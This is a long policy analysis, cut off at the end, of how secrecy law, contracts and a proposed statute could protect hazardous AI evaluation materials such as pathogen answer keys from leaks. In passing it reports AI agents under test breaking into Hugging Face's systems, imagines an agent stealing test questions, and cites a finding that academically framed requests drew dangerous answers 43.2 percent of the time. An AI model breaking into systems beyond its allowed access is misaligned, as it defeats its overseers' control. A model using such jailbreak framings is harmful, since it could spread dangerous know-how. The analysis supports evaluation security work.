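Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, is part of a government department, so its staff are Crown servants and the Official Secrets Act 1989 applies to them. Under Section 4, current or former Crown servants and government contractors commit an offence if they disclose, without lawful authority, information whose disclosure results in a crime or would be likely to result in one. This might cover a protocol for making a pathogen, though no court seems to have considered such a protocol.

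Section 4 depends on how the person got the information and what disclosing it could lead to, whoever wrote it. If the American non-profit lent the Institute its answer keys, a British official who leaked them could commit an offence, though an official at CAISSI who did the same would not violate Title 13 or CIPSEA. The accused has a defence if he did not know, and had no reasonable cause to believe, that the information was of this kind or that its disclosure would have such an effect. The maximum penalty is two years in prison and an unlimited fine.

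Section 5 extends the duty to outsiders, such as an expert to whom an official entrusts protected information in confidence, or a journalist who receives an official's unauthorised leak. It applies if they disclose the information knowing, or having reasonable cause to believe, that the Act protects it, whether or not they have sworn an oath. It does not cover someone who reposts material that a hacker stole from the Institute. The Act has no public-interest defence, as the House of Lords confirmed in the 2002 case of former intelligence officer David Shayler.

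The National Security Act 2023 has much harsher penalties but requires a link to a foreign state. Section 1 carries a maximum of life in prison for obtaining or disclosing protected information, which is information with access restricted to protect the safety or interests of the United Kingdom. The person must act for a purpose that they know, or ought reasonably to know, is prejudicial to those interests, and must either be acting for a foreign power or intend to benefit one. Section 2 creates a similar offence, with a maximum of 14 years, for trade secrets, which could include a private evaluator's test set. Neither section would apply to an official who leaked a report to a British newspaper only to expose a failing.

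### The AI laws of 2025 and 2026

Recent AI laws mostly require developers to disclose more about their safety testing. They protect confidential information mainly by allowing exceptions to that duty or by restricting what officials and auditors may disclose about the results they receive.

Article 78 of the European Union's AI Act requires the European Commission, national authorities, the bodies that certify high-risk systems and everyone else involved in applying the Act to keep the information they obtain confidential. It mentions trade secrets and public and national security, so evaluation results could qualify. But it does not make disclosure an offence, so an official who leaked could be punished only under staff rules or national law. A certifying body that lacks procedures for keeping its staff to the duty risks an administrative fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide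 turnover, whichever is higher. Someone who finds a leaked test online has no duty under the Act because they are not involved in applying it.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the state's first law on advanced AI, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. They may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers that fail to publish or report face civil penalties of up to $1 million, but these penalties do not apply to people who leak information. The law also bars developers from using contracts to stop their safety staff from telling certain authorities about a serious catastrophic danger.

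In September 2026 California enacted two laws on outside evaluators. One of them, SB 813, requires a state agency to set up, by January 2028, a voluntary system for designating independent organisations that assess AI risks. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), these organisations may redact their annual reports on the same grounds as developers, but they must describe and justify each redaction and keep the original for five years. The agency must consider "lapses in cybersecurity" when deciding whether to suspend or end a designation. An organisation that let hazardous questions leak could therefore lose its designation, but the law sets no fine or prison term for the leak.

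The companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and integrity, according to CIO Dive. A machine-generated summary of the March 2026 version in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* mentions a ban on unauthorised disclosure of information. Legislators later amended the bill and may have changed the ban. Either way, the ban would be a professional duty for auditors, so it would not bind a professor who checks a few answer keys as a favour unless she counted as an auditor.

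Like SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Its penalties apply to developers that fail to do so. There appears to be no comparable federal act. The bill to establish CAISSI in law had cleared only a House committee when Roll Call reported on it in June 2026.

According to AP, the White House accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed on September 29, 2026 provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. A signatory may well require its auditor to sign a confidentiality agreement, but an auditor who leaked a test would be breaking that agreement rather than the accord.

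### What each law covers

None of these laws defines hazardous evaluation materials or punishes every disclosure of them, so it remains true that no statute covers them as a class. Protection also varies by subject. The laws give nuclear evaluation materials some protection against disclosure by almost anyone who might hold them, but they would not clearly make it a crime for a university scientist in the United States to carelessly upload a privately written pathogen protocol.

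| Law | Material covered | Persons bound | Mental element | Maximum penalty | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act | Nuclear Restricted Data | Anyone; a milder offence for insiders | Intent, or reason to believe, that the data will injure the US or help a foreign nation; knowledge for insiders | Life; ten years with reason to believe; a $12,500 fine for the insider offence | Pathogens and cyberattacks |
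| Espionage Act, section 793 | Closely held defence information | Authorised and unauthorised holders | Usually wilfulness; gross negligence for some losses | Ten years | Material the government does not control |
| Export regulations | Technology for listed items, including many pathogens | Anyone who exports it or releases it to a foreign national | Wilfulness for crimes; none for civil penalties | 20 years and $1 million | Published material and fundamental research |
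| Federal trade secret law | Secrets with economic value | Thieves and knowing buyers or recipients | Intent to benefit someone else economically and to injure the owner, or knowledge of that injury; intent or knowledge of benefit to a foreign government for the graver offence | Ten years; 15 for the graver offence | Leaks without a commercial or foreign motive |
| Copyright | The wording of questions and protocols | Anyone who copies | None for civil claims; wilfulness for crimes | Mainly damages; up to five years for some commercial copying | Procedures retold in other words; most raw model outputs |
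| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Information on computers | Intruders | Intentional unauthorised access | One, five or ten years for the offences described | Recipients with permission; later reposting |
| Section 842(p) | Instructions for making or using certain weapons | Anyone | Intent that someone use them for a violent federal crime, or knowledge that the recipient plans to | 20 years | Leaks for money or publicity, and careless leaks |
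| Official Secrets Act 1989, sections 4 and 5 | Official information likely to lead to crime | Crown servants, contractors and some recipients | Knowledge or reasonable cause to believe, which officials must raise as a defence | Two years | Private evaluators' own leaks; reposting after a hack |
| National Security Act 2023, sections 1 and 2 | Protected information and trade secrets | Anyone with the required foreign link | Actual or constructive knowledge, plus the foreign link | Life; 14 years for trade secrets | Leaks with no foreign power involved |
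| EU AI Act, Article 78 | Information obtained in applying the Act | Officials, certifying bodies and others involved | None stated | No offence of disclosure; fines for certifying bodies without proper procedures | Outsiders |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Developers' safety plans and reports | Large developers | Not relevant to leaks | None for leaking | Everyone who leaks |
| California SB 813 | Designated evaluators' reports and security | Organisations that seek designation | None stated | Loss of designation | Individuals and undesignated evaluators |
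| White House accord | Signatories' internal controls and audits | Six companies, voluntarily | None | None | Everyone who leaks |

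## How far contracts can protect evaluation materials

Evaluators and AI developers already share hazardous evaluation materials under contracts and access policies. Few of the published terms specify consequences for recipients who break them.

### The terms in use now

Zhu and colleagues offer the restricted part of BioDisclose, their set of red-teaming prompts and replies, through controlled access. Under their policy, applicants should state a research purpose, an intended use, a plan for handling the data and an institutional affiliation. Approved users should agree not to pass the material on, use it to make models more capable or reproduce sensitive content in public. The team may also give each user only the material their project needs. But the policy specifies no sanction, and it doesn't require the user's institution to sign anything. The researchers belong to institutions in China,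 so they would probably have to sue an American user in an American court.

Navaie proposes a general procedure for deciding what to withhold. His "disclosure ladder" has four levels: public release, public release with redactions, controlled access for vetted outsiders, and delayed release. A committee that includes at least the lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert in the field must choose the level. The committee records who could misuse the material and how, how bad the harm could be, whether redaction or controlled access would reduce it, which level applies, and when to reconsider. The members sign a public log entry. Anyone who thinks the restriction is too broad can ask for a second review, in which at least half the reviewers must be new.

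Navaie wants committee members to risk their reputations so that they decide carefully. His procedure sets no similar consequence for the vetted outsiders who receive the material and could leak it.

The AI company OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside testers in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Testers must keep confidential information secret, take reasonable steps to protect it and get written approval before they publish. Confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models, the testers' own work product and the terms of the contract itself. The excerpts contain no sanction for a breach, though the full contracts may.

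In one of these excerpts, the duty of secrecy ends two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets. That period suits business information, which loses value as competitors catch up. But a protocol for making a pathogen would be just as dangerous after two years, and it might not qualify as a trade secret.

Outside testers will probably hold more sensitive material as developers give them deeper access. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish levels of access ranging from questioning a model to inspecting and retraining its internal workings. They warn that full transcripts of a developer's internal tests might reveal information about specific pathogens or weaknesses in the safeguards. They suggest protections including non-disclosure agreements, accounts that expire automatically, on-site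 reading rooms and logs of what each evaluator opened. Most of these make material harder to leak or leaks easier to trace, but none sets a penalty for leaking.

Some government institutes favour withholding the most dangerous material altogether. According to UK AISI, its Canadian counterpart has argued that evaluators should explain their purpose and methods but withhold sensitive details, such as datasets on biological weapons or cyberattacks.

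*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) discusses officially recognised private bodies that would assess AI systems. It recommends enforceable confidentiality duties combined with "data vaults", which restrict copying. A body that mishandled a company's proprietary information would lose its recognition and face further legal consequences. The proposal is meant to protect trade secrets, but a custodian could apply the same sanctions to the mishandling of hazardous material.

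A custodian can still sue for breach if a contract lists no sanctions, because ordinary contract law applies. But the custodian would have no agreed right to make a university investigate or to inspect a recipient's computer. The recipient would also sign without seeing the consequences they could face for a leak.

### A basic contract against the six leaks

Suppose the non-profit evaluator has emailed all 200 questions and answer keys to its 40 recipients. Each recipient has signed a simple non-disclosure agreement, but none of the 12 institutions has. If a recipient breaks the agreement, the non-profit can claim only its own losses, such as the cost of writing new questions. The claim would generally not cover victims' injuries if a terrorist used a leaked protocol. The damages a leaker faces may therefore depend little on how dangerous the leak is.

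Contracts work best against careless exposure. If a postdoc uploads the questions to a public website along with her code, the non-profit can ask her to remove them, and she will probably do so within hours. It can also suspend her access while it investigates. If nobody has downloaded the file, these steps may solve the problem. But the non-profit first has to learn of the upload, and the simple agreement doesn't require her to report it or hand over the website's download records.

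If a virologist sells the answer keys to an AI developer, the non-profit can stop sending her material the same day and sue her. Replacing the 100 pathogen questions would cost about $393,000 at the medical board's cost of $3,926 a question. But a lawsuit could take years, and legal fees can exceed the award, as the board's own cases show. The non-profit can complain to her university, but the university has not promised to act. Even Cleveland State, which had signed NIH's agreement, took about 29 months from the first complaints to dismiss Pesta. The non-profit may have more influence over the buyer, because it can refuse to test the buyer's models or tell customers that the company had the answers.

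A contract gives much less protection against someone who lied to get access. If a man falsely claims to check answer keys for a vaccine laboratory, the non-profit can cancel the agreement for fraud once it discovers the lie. But if he used a false name, the non-profit has nobody to sue, and the laboratory is not liable because it never agreed to the contract. The non-profit would do better to call the laboratory before sending anything, using a phone number it found independently.

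An employee of the non-profit might give a newspaper unredacted model outputs to show that a developer had played down a risk. The non-profit could dismiss her immediately and sue her for breaking her confidentiality agreement. A court might refuse to enforce the agreement against a report to the authorities about a serious danger, but a disclosure to the press would be less protected. The newspaper has not signed the agreement, and American courts very rarely stop a newspaper from publishing. The judge who blocked publication in the *Progressive* case relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which would not cover a pathogen protocol. The employee may also have accepted that she would lose her job, as Littlejohn accepted that he would face prosecution. If the contract let her take the full outputs to a named official, she would have less reason to go to a reporter.

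If an intruder copied the file from a recipient's poorly protected laptop, the non-profit would have no contract claim against the intruder, who had promised it nothing. It could sue the recipient, however, if the agreement set security standards that he had ignored.

The intruder may be an AI agent, which cannot be a party to a contract or pay damages. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) discusses an incident in July 2026 in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. If an agent stole the non-profit's questions, the non-profit would need a contract with the company that ran the agent. Such a contract could make the company responsible for whatever its agents did during a test, even if nobody at the company had intended it. Without one, the company would be liable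 only under other laws, such as those on negligence.

A blogger who finds the questions on a forum and reposts them has no contract with the non-profit either. But he probably has one with the website that hosts his blog, and many websites forbid dangerous or stolen content. The non-profit can report the post, and the website may remove it within a day. However, the non-profit cannot force the website to apply its own rules, and the blogger can move to another website.

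### Bringing in the institutions

The non-profit could improve its position considerably without new legislation. It should probably start by requiring all 12 institutions to sign alongside their researchers. An institution usually has more money than its researchers and can discipline them. The agreement could require each institution to report leaks within 24 hours, preserve computer records and investigate any breach the non-profit alleges.

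Universities may take months to negotiate such terms, and some refuse research that they cannot publish freely. A public university may also be immune from private lawsuits or unable to promise compensation. If a researcher leaves, his former university can no longer discipline him, so the non-profit still needs his personal promise.

The agreement with the institution abroad could require disputes to go to private arbitration. More than 170 countries have joined the New York Convention, a treaty under which their courts generally enforce foreign arbitration awards. No treaty covers American court judgments as widely. But an arbitrator cannot jail someone who ignores an order, and the non-profit might still need a local court to get a file deleted quickly.

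### Agreed damages and injunctions

With a liquidated damages clause, the non-profit would not have to prove its loss. It could set damages at $4,000 for each leaked question and support that figure with its bills for writing and checking the questions. The signer would then owe $800,000 for a leak of the full set. A court would probably reject a much larger sum meant to reflect the harm a pathogen could do to the public, because that harm is not the non-profit's loss.

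The agreed sum would matter most to an institution that could pay it. A developer that expected to earn millions from a better safety score might offer to pay it for the leaker. The clause could also tempt a careless researcher to hide an accident, so the non-profit might charge only its actual costs when a recipient reports one within a day.

The agreement could also make an injunction easier to get. Each recipient could accept in advance that a leak would cause irreparable harm, consent to an order to delete the files and agree on which court would hear the case. A judge can issue a temporary restraining order within a day or two, sometimes before hearing the other side. Federal courts normally limit such an order to 14 days if the other side had no notice. The recipient's concessions do not bind the judge, who may still want evidence of the danger.

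This speed matters most when a recipient has threatened to publish but has not yet done so.

### Marking the files

Labelling the answer keys as trade secrets would make it harder for recipients to claim they thought the files were public, and would help the non-profit show that it took reasonable steps to keep them secret. Under a contract like OpenAI's, recipients must keep trade secrets confidential even after the general two-year limit. But a label cannot make a published procedure secret, and a court may take the labels less seriously if the non-profit puts them on everything.

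The agreement should also mention the federal immunity for people who report suspected crimes to officials in confidence. If an employer leaves this notice out of its agreement with an employee, contractor or consultant, it cannot recover extra damages or lawyers' fees from that person under the federal trade secret law.

Watermarking each recipient's copy could help the non-profit trace a leak. It could write two equally difficult versions of each question and choose one at random for each recipient. If 20 questions appeared online, the chance that a particular innocent recipient had the same 20 versions would be 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. The chance that any of the other 39 recipients had them would be about one in 27,000.

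If only five questions leaked, each of the 39 innocent recipients would have a one in 32 chance of matching. On average, about 1.2 of them would match as well as the leaker, so the watermark would not identify anyone by itself. A leaker could also remove the marks by rewording the questions. Even a perfect match identifies only the copy, which a thief might have taken from an honest recipient. The non-profit should therefore investigate a match before punishing anyone.

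Watermarks are harder to add to answer keys, because changing a temperature or quantity in a laboratory procedure could make the answer wrong. The non-profit can still change the wording around the procedure.

### Viewing without download

The non-profit could also stop sending files and let recipients read the questions on its own system. It could record every question a recipient opens and close each account when the work ends. This would prevent most accidental uploads and leave fewer copies for a thief to find. If each recipient's chance of causing a leak in a given year fell from 1 percent to 0.2 percent, the chance of at least one leak among the 40 that year would fall from about 33 percent to 8 percent.

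It could also show each person fewer questions. If three experts checked each of the 200 answers, the 40 recipients would make 600 checks in total, or 15 each. One dishonest reviewer could then leak 7.5 percent of the set instead of all of it. A recipient could still photograph the screen or remember a procedure.

Some recipients also have to run the questions on other AI models, which means sending the text to the companies that operate them. A company could keep a copy or use the questions in training. OpenAI states that it has given outside testers "zero-data retention where needed", meaning it does not store their prompts. The non-profit could require this before any test, but it would usually have to trust the company to comply. If the developer provided a copy of the model, the non-profit could run it on its own computers instead, but few developers would share their most valuable models.

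Developers face the same problem when evaluators work inside their offices. In their paper on such embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers supervise the evaluators, limit what they take away and require a cooling-off period, which could stop an evaluator from joining a competitor immediately after seeing a company's secrets. These measures work less well for a volunteer who checks 15 answers from home, since few volunteers would give up future jobs for so little work.

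### A shared exclusion list

A person who leaked one evaluator's questions could currently ask another evaluator for access, and the second evaluator might not know about the leak. Custodians could agree to share the names of people who had seriously broken an agreement. A virologist who sold one answer key would then lose access to many collections, which is a heavier penalty than any single custodian could impose.

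The list would need safeguards because a false entry could ruin a career. The custodians could require written findings, give the accused person a chance to reply and remove names after a fixed period. Navaie's rule on appeals would also help, since it brings in reviewers who did not make the original decision. Competing custodians would need legal advice because a joint refusal to deal with someone can violate antitrust law.

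The list would do little to deter people who don't plan to work in the field, and it would miss anyone who applied under a false name. The custodians would also have to decide whether to freeze requests from people under investigation. A freeze might have kept the ABCD data from Pesta, but under that rule a false complaint could stop an innocent researcher's work.

### A federal body as the other party

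If recipients signed an agreement with a federal agency such as NIST instead of the non-profit, anyone who lied to get access could be prosecuted for making a false statement. The agency might also be able to bar someone who wilfully broke a serious agreement from most federal grants and contracts. Debarment, as this is called, normally lasts up to three years and applies across the federal government. It could deter a university scientist who depends on federal money more than a lawsuit would, but it would do little to deter someone who doesn't.

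Breaking a promise of secrecy that was sincere when made would still not be a crime. A federal contract could also give the public a new way to obtain the material, by requesting the agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act. The Act exempts confidential commercial information that outsiders supply, which could cover the non-profit's questions. The agency might have more trouble finding an exemption for dangerous but unclassified questions that its own staff wrote.

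The agency could avoid sharing the questions by running the tests itself. NIST has launched a programme that evaluates AI models on blind datasets, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. In such a programme, developers would submit their models and receive scores without needing the answer keys. Outside experts would still have to check that the questions were sound, so the agency would need confidentiality agreements for at least a few people.

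### When secrecy terms hide unwelcome findings

Stricter contracts could make AI testing less trustworthy. A developer that can forbid an evaluator to publish may hide embarrassing findings by claiming to protect the public from dangerous information.

OpenAI's published terms make this concern reasonable. Testers need the company's written approval to publish, and the outputs of an unreleased model count as confidential. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and never makes payment depend on the results. It also names three outside evaluators whose reports on its models appeared after its review. This shows that some evaluators have been able to publish, but not whether OpenAI refused or weakened other reports. Because the contract's terms are also confidential, a tester may not be free to explain what the company could block.

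Evaluators may also censor themselves. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that researchers who probe AI models risk losing access or receiving legal threats, which has led to calls for a "safe harbour", a promise by developers not to punish good-faith research. The shared exclusion list would make self-censorship worse if developers could add their critics to it. Only custodians should be able to add names, and only for mishandling material, not for publishing an unwelcome result.

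Charnock and colleagues recommend giving developers that host embedded assessments only a narrow right to redact sensitive information. The evaluator would keep editorial control, publish a detailed report at least every three months, and tell readers whether redactions affected the report's conclusions. Serious unresolved concerns would go to the developer's board or another oversight body. Under these terms, a developer could remove the steps of a dangerous procedure from a report but could not hide that its model had produced them.

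BioDisclose suggests that evaluators can report results separately from hazardous content. Zhu and colleagues published each system's rate of dangerous replies but withheld the most dangerous ones. They also plan to release grades and other labels separately from the text. A contract could likewise keep hazardous content secret for as long as it remains dangerous, while letting the evaluator report how often the model produced it.

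Some findings are harder to report without revealing hazardous information. Zhu and colleagues reported that requests framed as academic work got detailed or complete answers 43.2 percent of the time on average, more than any other approach they tried. Developers can use this finding to improve their safeguards, but attackers can also use it to decide where to start. A developer might reasonably ask for time to fix a specific weakness before an evaluator describes it. The contract should set a deadline for the fix, or the delay could become permanent.

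Someone also has to settle disagreements between the two sides about what is hazardous. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* proposes an independent arbitration authority to make final and binding decisions in disputes over access to information. An expert panel would handle disputes over findings, and unresolved issues would stay visible in the assessment record. The company and the oversight body would receive the full report, while the public would get a statement of the evaluation's scope, overall result and limits. If a developer withheld necessary information, the evaluator could report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so the refusal would not result in a pass.

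Navaie's committee would be quicker to set up, but it gives researchers more influence over their own case because the lead researcher sits on it and, at a company, the internal safety team can sometimes replace the outside expert. But Navaie requires a named external reviewer for claims that a method reduces catastrophic risk or that are used to justify releasing a model. Outside review matters most for these claims because developers have the most at stake in them.

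OpenAI's terms allow disclosures that a law or court order requires. This would protect a tester who received a subpoena, but it may not protect one who chose to warn a regulator about a dangerous model. California's SB 53 limits developers' contracts with their own safety staff, but an outside tester may not count as staff. An evaluator should therefore ask for an express right to report serious dangers to named authorities, including hazardous details if the authority can store them safely.

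An evaluator that needs the developer's goodwill may not use even a well-written right to publish. A developer that dislikes one report can decline to share its next model without breaking any contract. A contract that guaranteed access to several future models would reduce this pressure. Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, but a developer could presumably still look for a more agreeable auditor.

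## What a new statute would have to contain

Federal law already penalises the disclosure of some dangerous unclassified information, even if a private company wrote it and keeps it on its own premises. These rules are scattered across different statutes, as are the rules on protected government information. Mulligan and Elsea (2023) explain in *Criminal Prohibitions on Leaks and Other Disclosures of Classified Defense Information* that no single statute criminalises every unauthorised disclosure of protected government information.

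Four sets of rules cover security information about nuclear sites, chemical plants, other infrastructure and transport. They restrict information because an attacker could use it, whereas Title 13 and CIPSEA restrict it because it identifies someone. The four sets of security rules are therefore better models for a law on hazardous evaluation materials.

### Nuclear Safeguards Information

A nuclear plant's alarm layout could help a saboteur, but the plant's owner can't run the site without it. Congress created the category Safeguards Information for such details in 1980. Section 2167 of Title 42 of the U.S. Code requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to prohibit disclosures that could do significant harm by "significantly increasing the likelihood of theft, diversion, or sabotage". The NRC must use the minimum restrictions needed and justify each new rule to Congress. It cannot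 use the section to withhold information from the responsible congressional committees, and courts can review its decisions.

Trained staff called designators decide which documents qualify. The eCFR's *Protection of Safeguards Information* requires the first page to show the designator's name, title and organisation, the date of the decision, and a warning of civil and criminal sanctions. Readers need a work-related reason to see the document, an FBI criminal records check and a background check, but not a security clearance. Even a private citizen taking part in a licensing hearing can qualify for access. An evaluator whose experts have no clearances would find these rules much easier to work with than classification.

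Any person who "produces, receives, or acquires" the information must protect it, according to the eCFR, so the duty can cover someone who has signed no agreement. Violators face civil penalties whether or not they hold an NRC licence. A wilful violation is a crime under section 2273, punishable by up to two years in prison, or up to 20 if the offender intends to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage (U.S. Code).

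The programme's weaknesses have been mostly administrative. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Protection of Safeguards Information* (2012) counted 95 reported releases between March 2005 and October 2011. A "release" meant any failure to protect the information, including leaving a document on a desk where nobody else read it. Staff reported 56 releases the same day, but 24 took more than five days to report and four took more than 100. The reports went to several offices, none of which had the full count.

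The auditors also interviewed 46 people on the official list of designators. Sixteen did not know they were on it, and 21 had never designated anything. In 2011 an NRC employee who wanted to show protected material to an outside commenter found no guidance on how to do so, so she had the commenter sign a confidentiality agreement and read the material at NRC headquarters.

It is hard to tell how often the NRC has punished anyone for a leak. Its *Enforcement Program Annual Report* for 2006 lists 15 proposed civil penalties totaling $332,350 but leaves out security-related cases.

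### Chemical plants

The Department of Homeland Security had a similar category, Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information, for high-risk chemical plants. It covered documents such as site security plans and inspection records, and the Secretary could add similar information, according to the text of the rules on CustomsMobile. The rules applied to people who needed the information for their work, and to anyone else who received it and knew or should have known what it was. A violation could lead to a civil penalty, or to discipline for a federal employee, but the rules set no prison term.

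The programme's legal authority expired on July 28, 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it for two years, but a motion to consider the bill was blocked in the Senate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023). The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which ran the programme within DHS, states in *Chemical-Terrorism Vulnerability Information (CVI)* that it cannot enforce the programme's regulations. As of May 2026, CISA was exploring whether another of its powers could fill the gap, according to Legis1.

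Chemical Facility Security News (2025) reports that the government has kept the chemical security programme's secrecy rules going since the programme lapsed in July 2023, because it still holds sensitive records. But it is doubtful whether DHS could fine someone who leaked one of them today. In January 2024, an intruder got into the online system that held the plants' submissions, though CISA found no evidence that any data had been taken. To avoid the same doubt about enforcement, a statute on evaluation materials should keep its secrecy duties in force even if Congress ends the testing programme, because a pathogen protocol would remain just as dangerous.

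### Critical infrastructure

Protected Critical Infrastructure Information is information that a company voluntarily shares with DHS. A power company, for example, can report a weakness in its control system and mark the document with a statement claiming protection. DHS then checks that the information qualifies. Section 673 of Title 6, in the U.S. Code's *Domestic Security* (2024), exempts the information from public records requests. If the company submitted it in good faith, the section also bars anyone from using it directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's consent.

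The criminal penalty applies only to federal officers and employees, who can be imprisoned for up to a year and must be dismissed if they knowingly disclose the information without authority. A company engineer who leaks the same information commits no offence under this section.

Some of an evaluator's 80 cyberattack questions might qualify if they described real flaws in software that runs a power grid. The evaluator could submit those questions to DHS, but the penalty would not cover copies the evaluator sent to its 40 outside experts.

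The law handles public danger better than CIPSEA, which could prevent a statistical agency from telling a regulator about a dangerous AI model. DHS may use what companies submit to warn the public or other companies, as long as it protects the source and any proprietary details. It may also disclose the information for a criminal investigation.

Santa Clara County in California cited this protection when it refused a public records request for its digital maps. A state appeals court ruled against the county in 2009 because the federal law restricts governments that receive the information, and the county had submitted it.

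### Transport

Sensitive Security Information covers transport, mostly aviation. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) decides what qualifies, under a statute that protects information whose release would harm transportation security. The rules bind airlines, airports, their staff and contractors, and other people with authorised access. Violators face civil penalties, and federal employees can also lose their jobs, but the rules carry no criminal penalties.

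The limits of these rules became clear in 2009, when TSA posted an airport screening manual online. TSA had covered the sensitive passages with black boxes, but readers could copy the text underneath. Other websites reposted the whole manual, and members of Congress asked DHS what legal action could force them to remove it. The websites had no authorised access and had made no promise to TSA.

TSA has also used the label badly. In 2003, shortly after warning air marshals of a possible hijacking plot, it texted them that it was cancelling missions on overnight flights from Las Vegas. The message carried no security marking. One marshal, Robert MacLean, thought the cancellations were dangerous and told a reporter, and TSA reversed them. TSA dismissed him in 2006 for disclosing Sensitive Security Information, and only afterwards formally designated the message as such. In 2014 staff of the House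 oversight committee reported that TSA had applied the label inconsistently and had released some information against the advice of its own specialists.

Congress has tried to prevent abuse of the "sensitive security information" label by forbidding TSA to use it to conceal a violation of law, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment, or to restrain competition. A law on AI evaluations would need the same prohibitions, because both developers and officials could want to hide a bad test result.

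### Defining and designating the material

A new offence for evaluation materials could borrow from all four regimes. Like the nuclear statute, it should define the material it covers by the harm that disclosure could do. For example, it could cover material from an AI safety evaluation if unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to significantly increase the likelihood of a mass-casualty attack or a major attack on infrastructure.

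Whether material qualifies for protection depends on what readers could find anyway. A neighbouring section of the nuclear law, on unclassified information held by the Energy Department, lets the Secretary of Energy consider how likely an attack would be if the information had never been available. For AI evaluations, the better comparison is with what people can already get from libraries, websites and public AI models. By that test, most multiple-choice questions would not qualify, but a complete protocol that corrects errors in published versions might.

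The definition should also exclude test scores, the general method and the fact that a model gave dangerous help. The public needs this information to judge a developer, and an attacker usually gains little from it.

A private evaluator could propose that a file be designated as protected, and a federal office with relevant expertise could confirm or reject the designation within 30 days. The file would have provisional protection in the meantime. Federal review is needed because a private evaluator should not be able to make disclosing its own files a crime just by labeling them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has the AI expertise, but it lacks permanent leadership and would need biosecurity specialists from elsewhere in government.

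If the office confirmed the designation, the evaluator would mark each page and put the designator's name, the date, the expiry date and the penalty on the first page. The marks would help prosecutors prove that a leaker knew the rules. They would also prevent a repeat of MacLean's case, in which TSA labelled the information years after he disclosed it. The office would need to train its designators regularly, or it could end up with a list like the NRC's.

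### Persons, knowledge and penalties

The narrower version of the offence would bind only people who signed a federal access agreement for the material. It would require an official finding of danger before any criminal penalty applied, unlike Gellman's opt-in statute, which covers personal data. The broader version would bind anyone who knew that the material was designated, as the nuclear rules bind anyone who acquires Safeguards Information.

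In both versions the crime should require a wilful disclosure to someone not entitled to the material, by a person who knows of the designation. A scientist who attaches the wrong file to an email would not be a criminal, though she might owe a civil penalty. The penalties could increase with the person's intent:

- For careless handling, a civil penalty of up to $20,000 for a person and $200,000 for an institution.
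- For a wilful disclosure, up to two years in prison, as under the nuclear rules.
- For a wilful disclosure in return for payment, up to five years.
- For a disclosure intended to help someone carry out an attack, or to benefit a foreign power, up to 20 years.

The civil penalties would probably provide most of the deterrence, since a higher chance of punishment seems to deter people more than a longer sentence. But they could be slow to impose, because defendants might have a right to a jury trial. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that people accused of securities fraud have that right when the government seeks civil penalties.

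The law should waive the civil penalty for anyone who reports an accidental leak within 24 hours of discovering it and helps remove the file. It should also bar prosecutors from using that report, or evidence derived from it, against the person who made it. Someone who sold a file and then reported himself could still go to prison if investigators had independent evidence, such as bank records they already held. All reports should go to one office, which would then have the complete count that the NRC lacked.

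### Review and expiry

The nuclear rules already end protection for some information after a fixed time. Shipment schedules stop being Safeguards Information ten days after the last shipment in a series. Inspectors can also disclose a security defect more readily once the plant has corrected it, after considering whether similar plants have the same weakness.

Time-limited designation suits AI evaluations well. The designation of a prompt that defeats one model's safeguards could end 30 days after the developer repairs the model, unless the prompt still works on other models. A pathogen protocol's designation might last five years, after which the office would have to renew it or let it lapse.

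Recipients, journalists and other researchers should be able to ask the office to lift a designation and then appeal to a judge, who could read the material in private. The government should have to prove the danger, as it has to justify withholding documents in a public records case. A successful challenge would end the restriction but should not excuse an earlier leak. Otherwise, recipients could decide for themselves that a file was harmless.

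### The two versions against the six leaks

The table assumes that the evaluator has marked its answer keys and that every recipient has signed a federal access agreement.

| Leak | Signatories only | Anyone who knows of the designation |
|---|---|---|
| Careless exposure | Civil penalty for the recipient, waived after a prompt report | The same, since a careless person does not disclose wilfully |
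| Knowing disclosure for gain or credit | Up to two years in prison, or five if paid | The same, and a buyer who passes the file on is also liable |
| Access by deception | Liable for later disclosure if he signed, even under a false name | The same, and also covers a liar who never signed |
| Disclosure in the public interest | The insider is liable unless she used a protected channel | The newspaper is also liable on paper, but would have a strong free speech defence |
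| Theft by an outsider | No liability under this offence | Liable if he discloses the file knowing its status |
| Republication by a downstream holder | No liability | Liable on paper, but often protected by the First Amendment |

The broader version would add the most protection against thieves and people who later obtain the material. Intrusion law already covers many thefts, so the broader version would mainly affect people who repost the material, the group the Constitution is most likely to protect.

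A middle version of the statute could cover signatories, thieves, people who lie to get access, and anyone who pays or persuades a signatory to leak. All of them take part in getting the material improperly. It would not cover a blogger who finds the material on a forum.

### What the free speech cases allow

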